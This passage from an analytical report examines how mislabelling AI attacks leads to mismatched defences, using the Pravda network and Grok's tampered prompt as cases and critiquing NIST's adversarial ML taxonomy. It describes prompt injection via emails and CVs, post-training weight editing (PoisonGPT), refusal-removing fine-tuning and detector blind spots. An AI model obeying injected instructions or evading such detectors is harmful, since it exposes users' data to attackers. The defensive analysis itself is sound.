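The evidence is strongest for live search. In NewsGuard's audit, published on 6 March 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February. An article that recent is very unlikely to have been in the chatbot's training data. Seven of the eight chatbots that cite sources linked to the Pravda network at least once. According to the French government agency Viginum, the network's operators use search engine optimisation to push their pages up the search results.

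There is no comparable evidence that chatbots learned false claims in training. Two of the chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated false claims without citing anything, but they may have searched the web without citing what they found. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did this. A chatbot may also go along with a leading question. Training is still a plausible route, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a narrow behaviour. Blocking the network's own sites might not keep its claims out of training data, because they could also arrive indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles and notes on X often cited those sites.

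Alyukov and colleagues favour data voids as the explanation. All 34 Pravda citations they found came in response to narrow questions, such as one about 13 supposed Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none. This is good evidence about when Pravda pages appear, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because someone can fill a void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely here, because the network copies material on every subject instead of concentrating on obscure ones.

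*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a much larger study, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around the 2026 Latvian election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which a data void cannot explain. The Pravda network made up only 1% of the citations to these sources, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones if Pravda pages appear mainly when little else exists, while the big state outlets rank well in Russian on almost any topic.

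Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues saw no increase in these citations before the election, and attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources. An assistant that cites a Russian news agency's ordinary coverage has not necessarily been attacked. Calling this retrieval poisoning would lead investigators to look for an attacker when the company needs to change how its search ranks or labels sources.

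Each explanation calls for a different test and a different remedy:

| Explanation | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned the claim in training | Turn off search and ask again, with an invented claim for comparison | Filter the data before the next training run |
| Search finds planted pages | Record every page the model reads, remove the suspect ones and ask again | Change the ranking, exclude or label sources |
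| Reliable pages are missing | Look for independent coverage of the same claim | Have the assistant say that nobody has confirmed it; support more reporting |

Even a correct diagnosis does not guarantee an effective defence. GDI tested Claude with a list of 191 excluded sites, using questions chosen because mainstream outlets had not covered them. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that the list made no difference.

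One likely problem is that the same claims appear on other websites. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported those narratives, because many were on mainstream sites. Language models that read the pages did better, but the best scored only 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

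### Labels in news reports

NewsGuard's first sentence refers to the "retrieved data" of chatbots, but Meduza covered the report under the headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), though the article quotes the original phrase further down. NewsGuard's report also warns about false claims in training data, but the audit did not test for them. The headline suggests that AI companies should clean their datasets and retrain their models, while the evidence supported changes to search, which they could make without retraining. No company appears to have acted on Meduza's headline. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), based on the same audit, avoided the problem by describing an attempt to influence chatbot "results".

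In a November 2025 commentary, Alena Radina of the University of Technology Sydney treated "AI grooming" and "data poisoning" as the same thing (UTS, 2025). She tested the theory by asking ChatGPT and Copilot several questions and checking the links they gave, none of which led to Pravda sites. Radina rightly called the test anecdotal, but even a large version would have provided little evidence about training data, because links are evidence about search. Alyukov and colleagues have the same problem, since they define grooming as a form of data poisoning and then count links. Neither publication appears to have led anyone to adopt the wrong defence, but a reader could take the absence of Pravda links as evidence that the training data is clean.

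The third example concerns leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the agency wanted to build Wikipedia-style sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to capture search traffic and influence chatbots. *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary, described this as "poisoning" the data on which chatbots are trained. The summary reduced a broad effort to control sources to an attack on training data, which is one possible effect of the plan.

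The label again suggests filtering datasets. The plan called for that, for monitoring search results and, most directly, for getting the sites taken down, which would help however a chatbot might encounter them. A hosting provider blocked at least three such sites aimed at Armenia, although nothing suggests that it was responding to the label. A month later, InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reported on a study by the think tank Demos that correctly used the term "RAG poisoning" for false material planted where chatbots search.

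These articles are hand-picked examples, so they don't show how often the press gets such labels wrong. In one well-documented case, though, a developer used the Pravda audit as a reason to filter training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde trained an open model for 34 European languages. It cites NewsGuard's audit and says the network's apparent main aim was to flood training data. Tilde removed blacklisted websites, sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT. The topic filter removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

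Filtering the training data may have been the right defence for Tilde. It was a natural choice for a company building a model from scratch, and Tilde also had to comply with EU sanctions on Russian outlets. But the chatbots caught in the audit it cited were mostly using search. If a bank connects Tilde's model to the web, the filtering will not stop the model from retrieving a Pravda article published that morning. The broad topic filter may also have removed accurate Russian writing about history and war.

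### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

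This is the same kind of case as the bank employee in the first section who secretly rewrites the system prompt, and it fits none of the five attacks. Nobody had to change the training data or the weights, and the behaviour needed no trigger. It was not a jailbreak, because the users were asking ordinary questions. It was not prompt injection in the usual sense either, because the new instruction was in the system prompt, alongside xAI's own instructions.

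The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) is accurate but vague about the cause. Someone who read only the headline might check the weights for changes or look for an outside hacker. The article quotes xAI's admission that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI therefore needed tighter control over who can edit the prompt, a record of every edit and a quick way to undo one.

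xAI acted on the facts instead of the headline. It reversed the change and promised checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. The Decoder (2025) reported that the company had also posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publication lets outsiders notice a strange instruction, but only if the published prompt is the one Grok is actually running.

The public has only xAI's word for what happened, and the company did not say who made the change. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, so whatever review it had in place by May was not enough to prevent another.

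## Does a wrong label lead to a wrong defence?

xAI could repair Grok without an accurate headline because it already knew what had happened. A bank that buys an assistant, or an auditor who inspects one, may have little more to work from than a list of attack names. The argument that a wrong name can leave such a system unprotected runs as follows:

1. Attacks on AI systems pass through different parts of the system.
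2. Each control protects only some of those parts.
3. Rules and buyers often choose controls by the name of the attack.
4. Auditors accept the named control as evidence that the system can resist the attack.
5. Therefore, if the name is wrong, a system can comply with a rule and still be open to the attack.

The claims about engineering have good support, but those about how people choose and check controls have less. Much of the research relevant to this second group comes from ordinary cybersecurity or very small studies.

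### Which controls meet which attacks

The table shows how eight common controls work against the five attacks and retrieval poisoning. "Stops" means the control blocks the attack if used properly. "Reduces" means it works in some cases or limits the damage. The marks are judgements based on where each control sits in the system, not results of a common test. They assume that poison arrives before training, that an outsider edits the weights after release, and that retrieval poisoning plants false facts without instructions.

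| Control | Data poisoning | Weight editing | Backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | Retrieval poisoning | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data for poison | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect | Removes some bad examples, but never sees the finished weights or live text |
| Checking the developer's signature on the weights | No effect | Stops | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reveals changes made after signing, including backdoors added then |
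| Refusal training | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Teaches the model to decline forbidden requests and may weaken what poison taught it |
| Detector for hostile instructions in the input | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Looks for suspicious text, while a trigger or a false fact can look ordinary |
| Limits on who can add documents to the search collection | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | Keeps out planted pages, but not emails or users' messages |
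| Least privilege for tools | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | Limits what a misled model can do, but not what it can say |
| Output filter for harmful content | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Catches recognisably harmful answers whatever caused them |
| Suspending abusive accounts | No effect | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Works only if the attacker needs an account |

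Only one entry in the table is "stops". A bank that mistook a prompt injection for data poisoning might pay for data filtering and signature checks, neither of which affects the attack. Mislabelling an attack does much less harm if it happens to lead to an output filter or least privilege, because those help against most of the attacks in the table. The second premise is therefore true of some controls but only weakly true of others.

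Security engineers usually reply that nobody should depend on one control anyway. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), for example, cites tests in which single defences proved brittle and calls for layers. If an attack gets past layer i with probability mᵢ, and the layers fail independently, it gets past all n layers with probability

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Two independent checks that each miss 30% of attacks will together miss 9%. But a check misses every attack that doesn't pass through it, so three layers of protection around the training data will still let through every prompt injection.

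Layers of defence make up for a wrong label only if they sit at different points in the system. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, an open guide to threats and controls, recommends limiting what the system can do, as a further layer behind the model's training and the filters. David C suggests also logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. A bank with all of these layers could mislabel an injection and still be fairly safe, but a bank that chose every layer from a list of defences against data poisoning might not be.

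Real attacks also combine several classes, so asking for the right name could seem pointless. In an example from the OWASP AI Exchange, an intruder breaks into a training database, adds poisoned samples and later sends the finished model inputs that exploit what it learned. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* cites retrieval poisoning combined with prompt injection against systems that save their own answers for later retrieval.

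Attacks with several steps are a good reason to allow more than one label. They do not undermine the first premise, because each step still passes through a particular part of the system. If the attacker needs every step, blocking any one of them stops the attack, so an investigator who names all the steps has more places to intervene. An incident form with one box for "attack type" has no room to record them all.

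### Choosing controls by name

No published study appears to have given security staff a mislabelled attack and recorded which controls they chose. That experiment would test the third premise directly and would not be hard to run.

The closest evidence is a small case study, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which applied three published methods for finding threats to one company's software. The software reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them, using language models that the company rents. One method, which relied mostly on older categories such as evasion and model theft, missed prompt injection altogether, even though the software reads text from outsiders. None of the three covered the supply chain, which is how a tampered model would reach a company that trains none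 of its own.

All three methods produced threats that the researchers classed as "data and model poisoning", and they applied that label to the incoming emails, among other things. They used "data poisoning" broadly, for manipulated data entering any workflow with a language model, so the label was not an error. But a developer at the company who looked up poisoned data in Google's list of controls would find training data sanitisation, which the company cannot carry out.

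Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". This suggests that the list a team works from affects which attacks it considers. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did not study which controls the team later adopted, and another company might have reacted differently.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) found that evasion and poisoning did happen in practice, but that practitioners still seemed more concerned about ordinary security problems such as access control. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) examined how practitioners separate attacks on machine learning from other security threats, which is a much coarser distinction than the one between retrieval poisoning and prompt injection.

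*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) found that knowledge of AI security had no influence on the threat models that people in its sample used in practice. If that holds more widely, teaching people the right names may change little unless the forms and rules they work with also change. The paper also criticises academic work on poisoning and backdoors for assuming that attackers can alter an impractically large share of the training data. The later experiments with 250 poisoned documents have weakened that criticism for language models.

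Better evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity, where organisations have for years used MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against conventional computer systems. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 81% of enterprises used it, and a 2022 survey in which 48% of organisations used it extensively for security operations and another 41% used it to a limited extent. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, by Virkud, Inam and colleagues, cites a survey in which 57% of security professionals used the catalogue to judge products they had already installed. The paper also found at least 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their marketing.

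Buyers may well treat lists of AI attacks the same way, whatever the publishers intended. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that OWASP's top 10 for language models is intentionally incomplete, and describes top 10 lists as more for awareness. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues still measured their three methods against that top 10. This was reasonable because their study needed a common scale, but it also shows how easily people can start using a list meant for awareness to test coverage.

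If people do choose controls by name, there is a case for making the names broad. A law may stay in force for decades, while the term "prompt injection" dates only from 2022. A list of specific attacks can become badly outdated, as the method that missed prompt injection shows. A broad duty to prevent manipulation of a model's behaviour would have covered the attack before anyone had named it.

This argument is strong for laws but weaker for lists of controls. A broad category can cover a new attack, but the controls listed under it may not work against that attack. For instance, "poisoning" can include attacks on an assistant's saved notes, while the only control listed is still a check on training data. Legislators can reasonably keep the broad term if someone else regularly updates the controls.

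### Accepting the named control as evidence

Virkud and colleagues describe consultants who audit how much of ATT&CK a client covers, and mention that insurers might soon take coverage into account when they set premiums. To find out what coverage is worth, the researchers examined the detection rules of three commercial security products. Each rule is labelled with one or more ATT&CK techniques, and a technique counted as covered if a product had at least one rule labelled with it.

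By this measure, the products covered between 48% and 55% of 191 techniques. When the researchers left out rules marked as low or medium risk, which busy staff are less likely to act on, coverage fell to about 25%. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any product, in some cases because software on the protected computer could never observe them. No such product could meet an auditor's demand for full coverage.

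The researchers then examined 37 specific threats, such as particular malicious programs, that at least two products had rules for. Vendors often gave the same threat different but equally valid technique names. Two banks could therefore get different scores for detecting the same malicious program, or the same score for detecting different things. This is good evidence that some evaluators treat a technique name as proof of protection, and that it is poor proof. The evidence concerns conventional software, though, and AI attacks might be easier or harder to label.

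The available studies of AI systems show how a truthful test report can mislead, but not how often auditors are misled. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors sold or released to detect prompt injection. They missed 1% to 14% of jailbreaks, but 69% to 97% of attacks in which instructions hidden in a document made a model abandon its task. A supplier could test such a detector on jailbreaks and, without saying anything false, report excellent results under the heading "prompt injection".

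The gap varies greatly with the test data. Fomin found a much smaller gap for Prompt Guard 2, one of the detectors Biswas used. Biswas traced the misses to the detectors' tendency to react to harmful wording instead of to instructions that appear where none belong. Two detectors that share this tendency will probably miss many of the same attacks, so buying a second one may add much less protection than the multiplication above suggests.

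Even an accurate label on a test may be too vague. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared detectors on two benchmarks that contain indirect prompt injections: BIPIA, which includes attacks hidden in emails and tables, and AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools. The detector PIGuard caught nearly every attack in BIPIA, the benchmark that a 2025 evaluation had used to conclude that PIGuard was effective. Detectors designed for agents caught most of the attacks in AgentDojo but missed most of those in BIPIA. The label "tested against indirect prompt injection" would be true of either kind of product.

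*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also distinguishes safety evaluations from jailbreak evaluations, a difference that a buyer could easily overlook. A safety evaluation sends a model plainly worded harmful requests. A jailbreak evaluation disguises the same requests, for example as role-play or in code, and measures how much worse the model behaves. A good safety score is therefore not evidence that the model resists jailbreaks, and neither result shows the bank what happens when a stranger's email contains a request for customer records.

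The fourth premise is plausible, and the habit exists in conventional security. But none of these studies followed an auditor through an assessment of an AI system, so they do not establish how common the habit is in such assessments.

### How consistently people name incidents

The argument also depends on people mislabelling attacks. Many security researchers believe that jailbreaking and prompt injection are often confused. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* also states that the two are "often conflated", but gives no count of how often this happens. Nobody seems to have asked several people to sort the same incidents into data poisoning, weight editing, backdoors, prompt injection, jailbreaking and retrieval poisoning, and then measured how well they agreed.

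The nearest test covered only five incidents. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a classification of AI security incidents, and three of the people who developed it labelled the five. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels that two coders share divided by the number that either of them used. If one coder writes "prompt injection" and "data leak" and the other writes only "prompt injection", the index is ½. The three coders' average was 0.71, and ChatGPT's agreement with them was about 0.55. People who had not designed the scheme would probably agree less, and ChatGPT may do better now than in 2024.

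*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) measured agreement on a related task, labelling what organisations did after an AI incident. It used Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two people who agree in 90% of cases, when chance alone would produce 80%, get a kappa of 0.5. The two annotators scored 0.76 overall, which is usually considered substantial agreement. For the subcategory of measures against conflicts of interest, they scored only 0.17, little better than chance. If agreement on attack names is similarly uneven, the average would matter less to the bank than the agreement on the two names it is likely to confuse.

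Public incident records do not show whether wrong labels lead to wrong defences, because many of them do not sort incidents by type of attack. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that some classifications record why an incident happened and others record the harm it caused, and that none has covered the whole AI Incident Database. A classification by harm cannot guide the choice of control, because the same harm can have different causes. A false fraud hotline, for example, could come from poisoned training data, edited weights or a planted help page.

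Databases also differ in what they include. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects to the inclusion of one entry about industrial waste from a data centre and another about a copyright lawsuit. Anyone counting entries to find the most common attacks would have to remove such cases first.

Sometimes investigators lack the facts they need to name an attack correctly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable. Even the full text of an instruction may not be enough to classify it. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to waive a required qualification and shortlist a job candidate. The instruction is an attack if it comes from an ordinary evaluator,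 but a valid exception to policy if it comes from an authenticated administrator. Even with a better definition of prompt injection, an investigator would still need a record of who sent the instruction and what authority that person had.

### Which rules the argument reaches

A rule can require an outcome without naming any attack, for instance that a bank's assistant must never send one customer's records to another person. If the bank tests for that outcome directly, the attack's label doesn't matter. The OWASP AI Exchange contrasts newer outcome-based regulation, such as the EU AI Act, with standards that focus on controls, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security management.

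An outcome-based law avoids the problem of wrong labels only as far as people can test the outcome directly. Tests can easily miss a rare backdoor trigger, for example, so an assessor may also ask how the developer built the model and which safeguards it used, and will probably take those questions from a list of named attacks.

The argument that a wrong label leads to a wrong defence applies most clearly to checklists, supplier questionnaires, contract warranties and compliance software that match an attack name to a control and accept the control as proof. It applies much less to a rule that requires least privilege in every system, because that duty doesn't depend on how an attack is labelled. It also doesn't apply to a broad definition whose controls cover everything it includes.

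The third and fourth premises are uncertain, so nobody can say how often a wrong name leaves a system exposed. But to show that it can happen under a particular rule, we only need to describe a system that has every control the rule requires and would still fall to the attack.

### Three faults

Where such a system exists, the rule may have any of three faults, and each needs a different repair.

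A standard may use one name for two attacks but list controls for only one. Suppose it counts jailbreaking as prompt injection and requires only a filter for harmful content. A supplier with an excellent filter would comply, but a stranger's email could still make its AI agent forward customer records. The committee that writes the standard could fix this by also requiring limits on the agent's tools.

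A rule may also leave an attack out, which is harder to notice because every sentence in the rule can be correct. A reader has to trace the path through the system, from training data and weights to context and tool calls, and look for a point that no control protects. The omission is not a fault if the rule is deliberately narrow and another rule covers the rest, but a buyer who relies on only one of them will still have the gap.

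Finally, a rule may name the right attack and the right control but assign the duty to the wrong party. The OWASP AI Exchange divides responsibility according to who trains the model and who runs it. A customer that rents a model is responsible for its own prompts, retrieved data and tool permissions, while the supplier is responsible for the training and the servers. One product may combine a rented model, a classifier the company runs itself and a search model it has fine-tuned, so the guide advises recording responsibilities for each component.

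If a rule tells the bank to filter its provider's pre-training data, the bank can only pass the demand on and check the evidence that comes back, although the OWASP AI Exchange notes that providers are typically not very open about their safeguards. The opposite mistake, placing every duty on the provider, may be more dangerous because nobody then has to protect the bank's help pages or restrict its assistant's tools, and the provider may have no access to either.

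## NIST's definitions and the controls built on them

The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST is voluntary, and they state that it creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. They leave organisations to decide how much risk to accept. But they intend it to inform other standards, and in slides about the 2025 edition, Vassilev calls it "the standard" and mentions a future API that would serve the taxonomy to other software. A buyer can also make a voluntary document binding by citing it in a contract, as some federal purchasing rules do with NIST publications. A confused definition could therefore end up in documents that people have to follow.

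### Changes between the editions

The previous edition, which Vassilev and colleagues published in January 2024 but dated 2023, had a section called "Direct Prompt Injection Attacks". The March 2025 edition renamed it "Direct Prompting Attacks" and covers both jailbreaking and direct prompt injection there. This brought the taxonomy closer to the distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection, which Simon Willison had criticised an earlier NIST version for ignoring.

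For generative models, the new edition also puts data poisoning and model poisoning under separate headings instead of one. It drops a subsection on deserialisation attacks, in which a model file runs malicious code when software loads it. The omission is defensible because such a file can attack a computer in the same way as any other malicious software. But a bank that used the 2025 edition as its only checklist would find just a brief mention of scanning model files.

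The most important addition for people who write rules is an index that gives attacks identifiers such as NISTAML.018. NIST expected the index to make communication between practitioners more consistent. NIST planned to update the report every year (NIST, 2025), but in October 2026 its page on control overlays still cited the 2025 edition.

### One identifier for jailbreaks and injections

In the glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack (one made by the system's main user) that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. They define prompt injection as an attack that exploits how a system joins untrusted text to a prompt written by someone more trusted. An attack can fit both definitions, but a bank could still apply them consistently.

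The index is harder to use. It has no entry for jailbreaking or direct prompting attacks. It lists NISTAML.018 as "Prompt Injection", but in the body of the report the same identifier labels the whole section on direct prompting, including jailbreaks. Injections by third parties have a separate identifier, NISTAML.015.

Suppose the bank's questionnaire asks a supplier for its controls against "NISTAML.018, Prompt Injection". The supplier describes its safety training, its detector for harmful content and its policy of banning abusive users, all listed in that section as mitigations. The answer is honest and fits the identifier, but a fraudster's email could still make the assistant forward customer records. A buyer who also asked about NISTAML.015, the adjacent entry in the index, would avoid this problem, but software that looked up only one identifier might not.

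The index also lists only prompt injection under "misuse violations", but Vassilev and colleagues recognise another way to enable misuse. In "fine-tuning circumvention", someone trains a model further to remove its refusals. This attack appears in the glossary and their diagram of attacks but has no identifier. A detector for jailbreak prompts wouldn't catch it, because someone who has removed a model's refusals doesn't need a jailbreak prompt.

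The terms are also used inconsistently within the sections. The mitigations for direct prompting begin as advice against "direct prompt injections", but the first ones are training methods that make harmful capabilities harder to reach, which defend against jailbreaking. The section on indirect injection describes attackers who put a jailbreak into a document or web page, although the glossary limits jailbreaks to attacks by the main user. A person reading the full text would probably understand the advice despite these errors, but an incident database that enforced the glossary would have to reject one of the labels.

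Several other identifiers lead to text that doesn't match their names:

| Identifier | Entry in the index | Text it leads to | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.013 | Data poisoning, for predictive and generative AI | Poisoning that makes a predictive model worse at everything | A language model developer finds advice to watch accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes |
| NISTAML.018 | Prompt injection | Every kind of direct prompting attack | A supplier covers users but not third parties |
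| NISTAML.037 | "Training Data Attacks", under privacy | Poisoning of generative models during training | A search for privacy controls returns poisoning |
| NISTAML.016 and .017 | None | Third-party injections that disable or slow a system | Software built from the index does not recognise them |

In June 2025 a notice on the official page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues reported an error on page x. Page x contains the whole index for predictive AI and the beginning of the one for generative AI, including an entry for NISTAML.018. The notice does not describe the error, but it refers readers to a list of changes planned for a future revision. Anyone who has copied identifiers into a questionnaire or a compliance product should compare them with that list.

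### Weight edits after training

Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference with a model during its training stage. Model poisoning is poisoning in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. Under these definitions, nobody can poison a model that has finished training.

NIST's report describes model poisoning differently outside its glossary. One section says that these attacks try to "directly modify the trained ML model". Another gives openly available weights as one way an attacker might gain control of a model's parameters. The glossary definition excludes PoisonGPT, which Huynh and Hardouin made by editing GPT-J long after its developer had finished training it, but both of these descriptions fit it.

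The training stage can continue after a system is released. Vassilev and colleagues give three examples of real poisoning, all carried out after release. Users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, in less than 24 hours in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the security service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify them. The glossary covers these attacks because the systems were still learning from what people sent them. It doesn't cover PoisonGPT, because Huynh and Hardouin rewrote a weight matrix without training the model on new examples.

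The broader reading is better. Without it, the taxonomy would have no category for edits to finished weights, because the attacks it lists for deployed models work through the text or data a model receives. NIST could fix the glossary by adding "or afterwards" to the definition of poisoning.

The list of defences has a more serious gap. For predictive AI, most defences against model poisoning concern federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model and send their changes to a central server. The server can discard changes that look suspicious, but this does not protect a bank that downloads a finished model. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers of training data issue hashes so that developers can check what they download. They also suggest scanning model files for vulnerabilities and using interpretability research, which studies a model's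 internal workings, to look for backdoors.

That list doesn't include checking a hash or signature of the finished weights. Even if a developer verified its training data and a bank scanned the model file, the bank could still load PoisonGPT. In a later discussion of large datasets, Vassilev and colleagues do recommend cryptographic proof of origin and integrity to reassure people further down the supply chain, but a reader who goes straight from "model poisoning" to its mitigations would miss that recommendation.

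### Backdoors and poisoned retrieval

The glossary has no entry for "backdoor" alone. It defines a "backdoor poisoning attack" as a poisoning attack that makes a model behave as the attacker chose when its input follows a certain pattern. A backdoor added by editing finished weights therefore has the same problem as PoisonGPT.

The body of the report is again broader than the glossary. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors that attackers add through source code, a model's structure or malicious updates in federated learning. They also contradict themselves about the access an attacker needs. They write on one page that backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the test data, and on the next that control of the source code can be enough.

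The entry for "trojan" is also confusing. It describes a hidden, malicious change to a model, which would cover backdoors of every origin. But it also lists the word as interchangeable with "backdoor pattern", which the same glossary defines as a change to an input. A supplier that promises to "screen for trojans" could mean that it inspects the model's weights or only that it filters incoming messages, so a buyer should ask which it does.

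The narrow definition probably does little harm to someone who reads the recommended defences. These include cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger, and inspecting and repairing the model, and only the first depends on the backdoor having come from poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that researchers designed most of these defences for image classifiers with fixed triggers. They cite a result that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack.

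Poisoned retrieval has the opposite problem, because it belongs to a broad category whose defences address only some of the attacks in it. Vassilev and colleagues put "knowledge base poisoning", including the PoisonedRAG attack, under indirect prompt injection. This makes sense if attacks are grouped by access, since in both cases the attacker controls material that the model reads while running. But most of the defences listed there concern instructions, such as training models to give less authority to outside text, marking that text as untrusted, or filtering instructions out of it.

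None of these would catch the planted page with the false fraud hotline, because the page contains no instruction. Vassilev and colleagues also advise, more generally, letting models reach untrustworthy sources only through well-defined interfaces. This could help, and the bank's own list of phone numbers would be one way to apply it. The section should say explicitly that false facts need such controls.

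### Advice that works under any name

Despite these problems, the taxonomy has a sound structure. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's access and goal, which are more useful for choosing a defence than the attack's name. They also say that people adopt many of the defences because they seem to work, without proof that they will resist new attacks.

Two of the limits they discuss matter particularly to buyers. Tests may underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could do, and a language model that screens another model's inputs or outputs may fail on the same attacks as the model it protects. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can bring that behaviour out. So training that makes the behaviour rarer can help without making the model safe against every prompt.

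NIST's most valuable advice is to treat a model as an untrusted component. The chapter on generative AI includes versions of this advice under supply chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect injection. A bank, for example, should assume that a model may produce whatever an attacker wants, and limit the damage by restricting the data the model can access and the actions it can take.

Because the advice appears in all three places, a bank could misname an attack and still find the right advice. If the bank recorded the fraudster's email as model poisoning, it would find advice in the section on supply chain attacks to limit the harm from an attacker who controls the model's output. But if it recorded the email as data poisoning, NISTAML.013 would lead it to the chapter on predictive AI. The defences there are cleaning the training data and changing the training method, and neither would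 stop the assistant from forwarding records.

### Testing the draft control overlays

An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue, and adapts them to a particular situation. In the January 2026 outline for predictive AI, NIST worked through 11 controls as examples and paired each with one or more attack identifiers. It listed nearly 50 others that it might include.

The outline is an early draft, so NIST can still correct the problems described below. NIST says the list of controls is incomplete and asks readers to point out gaps. The outline also assumes that an organisation already has the standard controls for a system of moderate importance. An organisation that has them would be less exposed than the outline alone suggests.

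NIST had planned to publish fuller drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. By October, it had renamed the project page but had not posted a new draft there. Following an executive order, NIST now uses "super intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". In SP 800-53, "SI" already stands for "system and information integrity", a family of controls, several of which are in the outline.

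**Detecting unauthorised commands.** Under control SI-03(08), an organisation checks incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". NIST pairs the control with NISTAML.026, its identifier for model poisoning that changes a model's results. This pairing is a poor fit because an employee who poisons a model by editing its weights through an administrator's account sends no suspicious input, so the check could miss the attack.

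Prompt injection could also get past these controls. One of NIST's two example systems reads job applicants' CVs and predicts who will succeed. If that system uses a language model, an applicant can hide an instruction in a CV, as in David C's example. A search for system commands would not find the instruction because it is in ordinary English, and the taxonomy doesn't list prompt injection among attacks on predictive AI.

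Leaving it out of the predictive overlay is defensible, because NIST plans another volume for generative AI and says organisations can combine overlays. But an employer might look only at the predictive volume because the system makes predictions. Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models can do predictive tasks. A sentence telling readers to choose an overlay by the kind of model as well as its task would prevent this mistake.

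NIST's other example system uses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail. If someone edits its weights so that it ignores warning signs in one type of pump, the attack again falls under NISTAML.026, because the model still runs but gives a wrong answer. The worked controls for that identifier are keeping a record of the approved configuration, scanning for vulnerabilities and detecting unauthorised commands.

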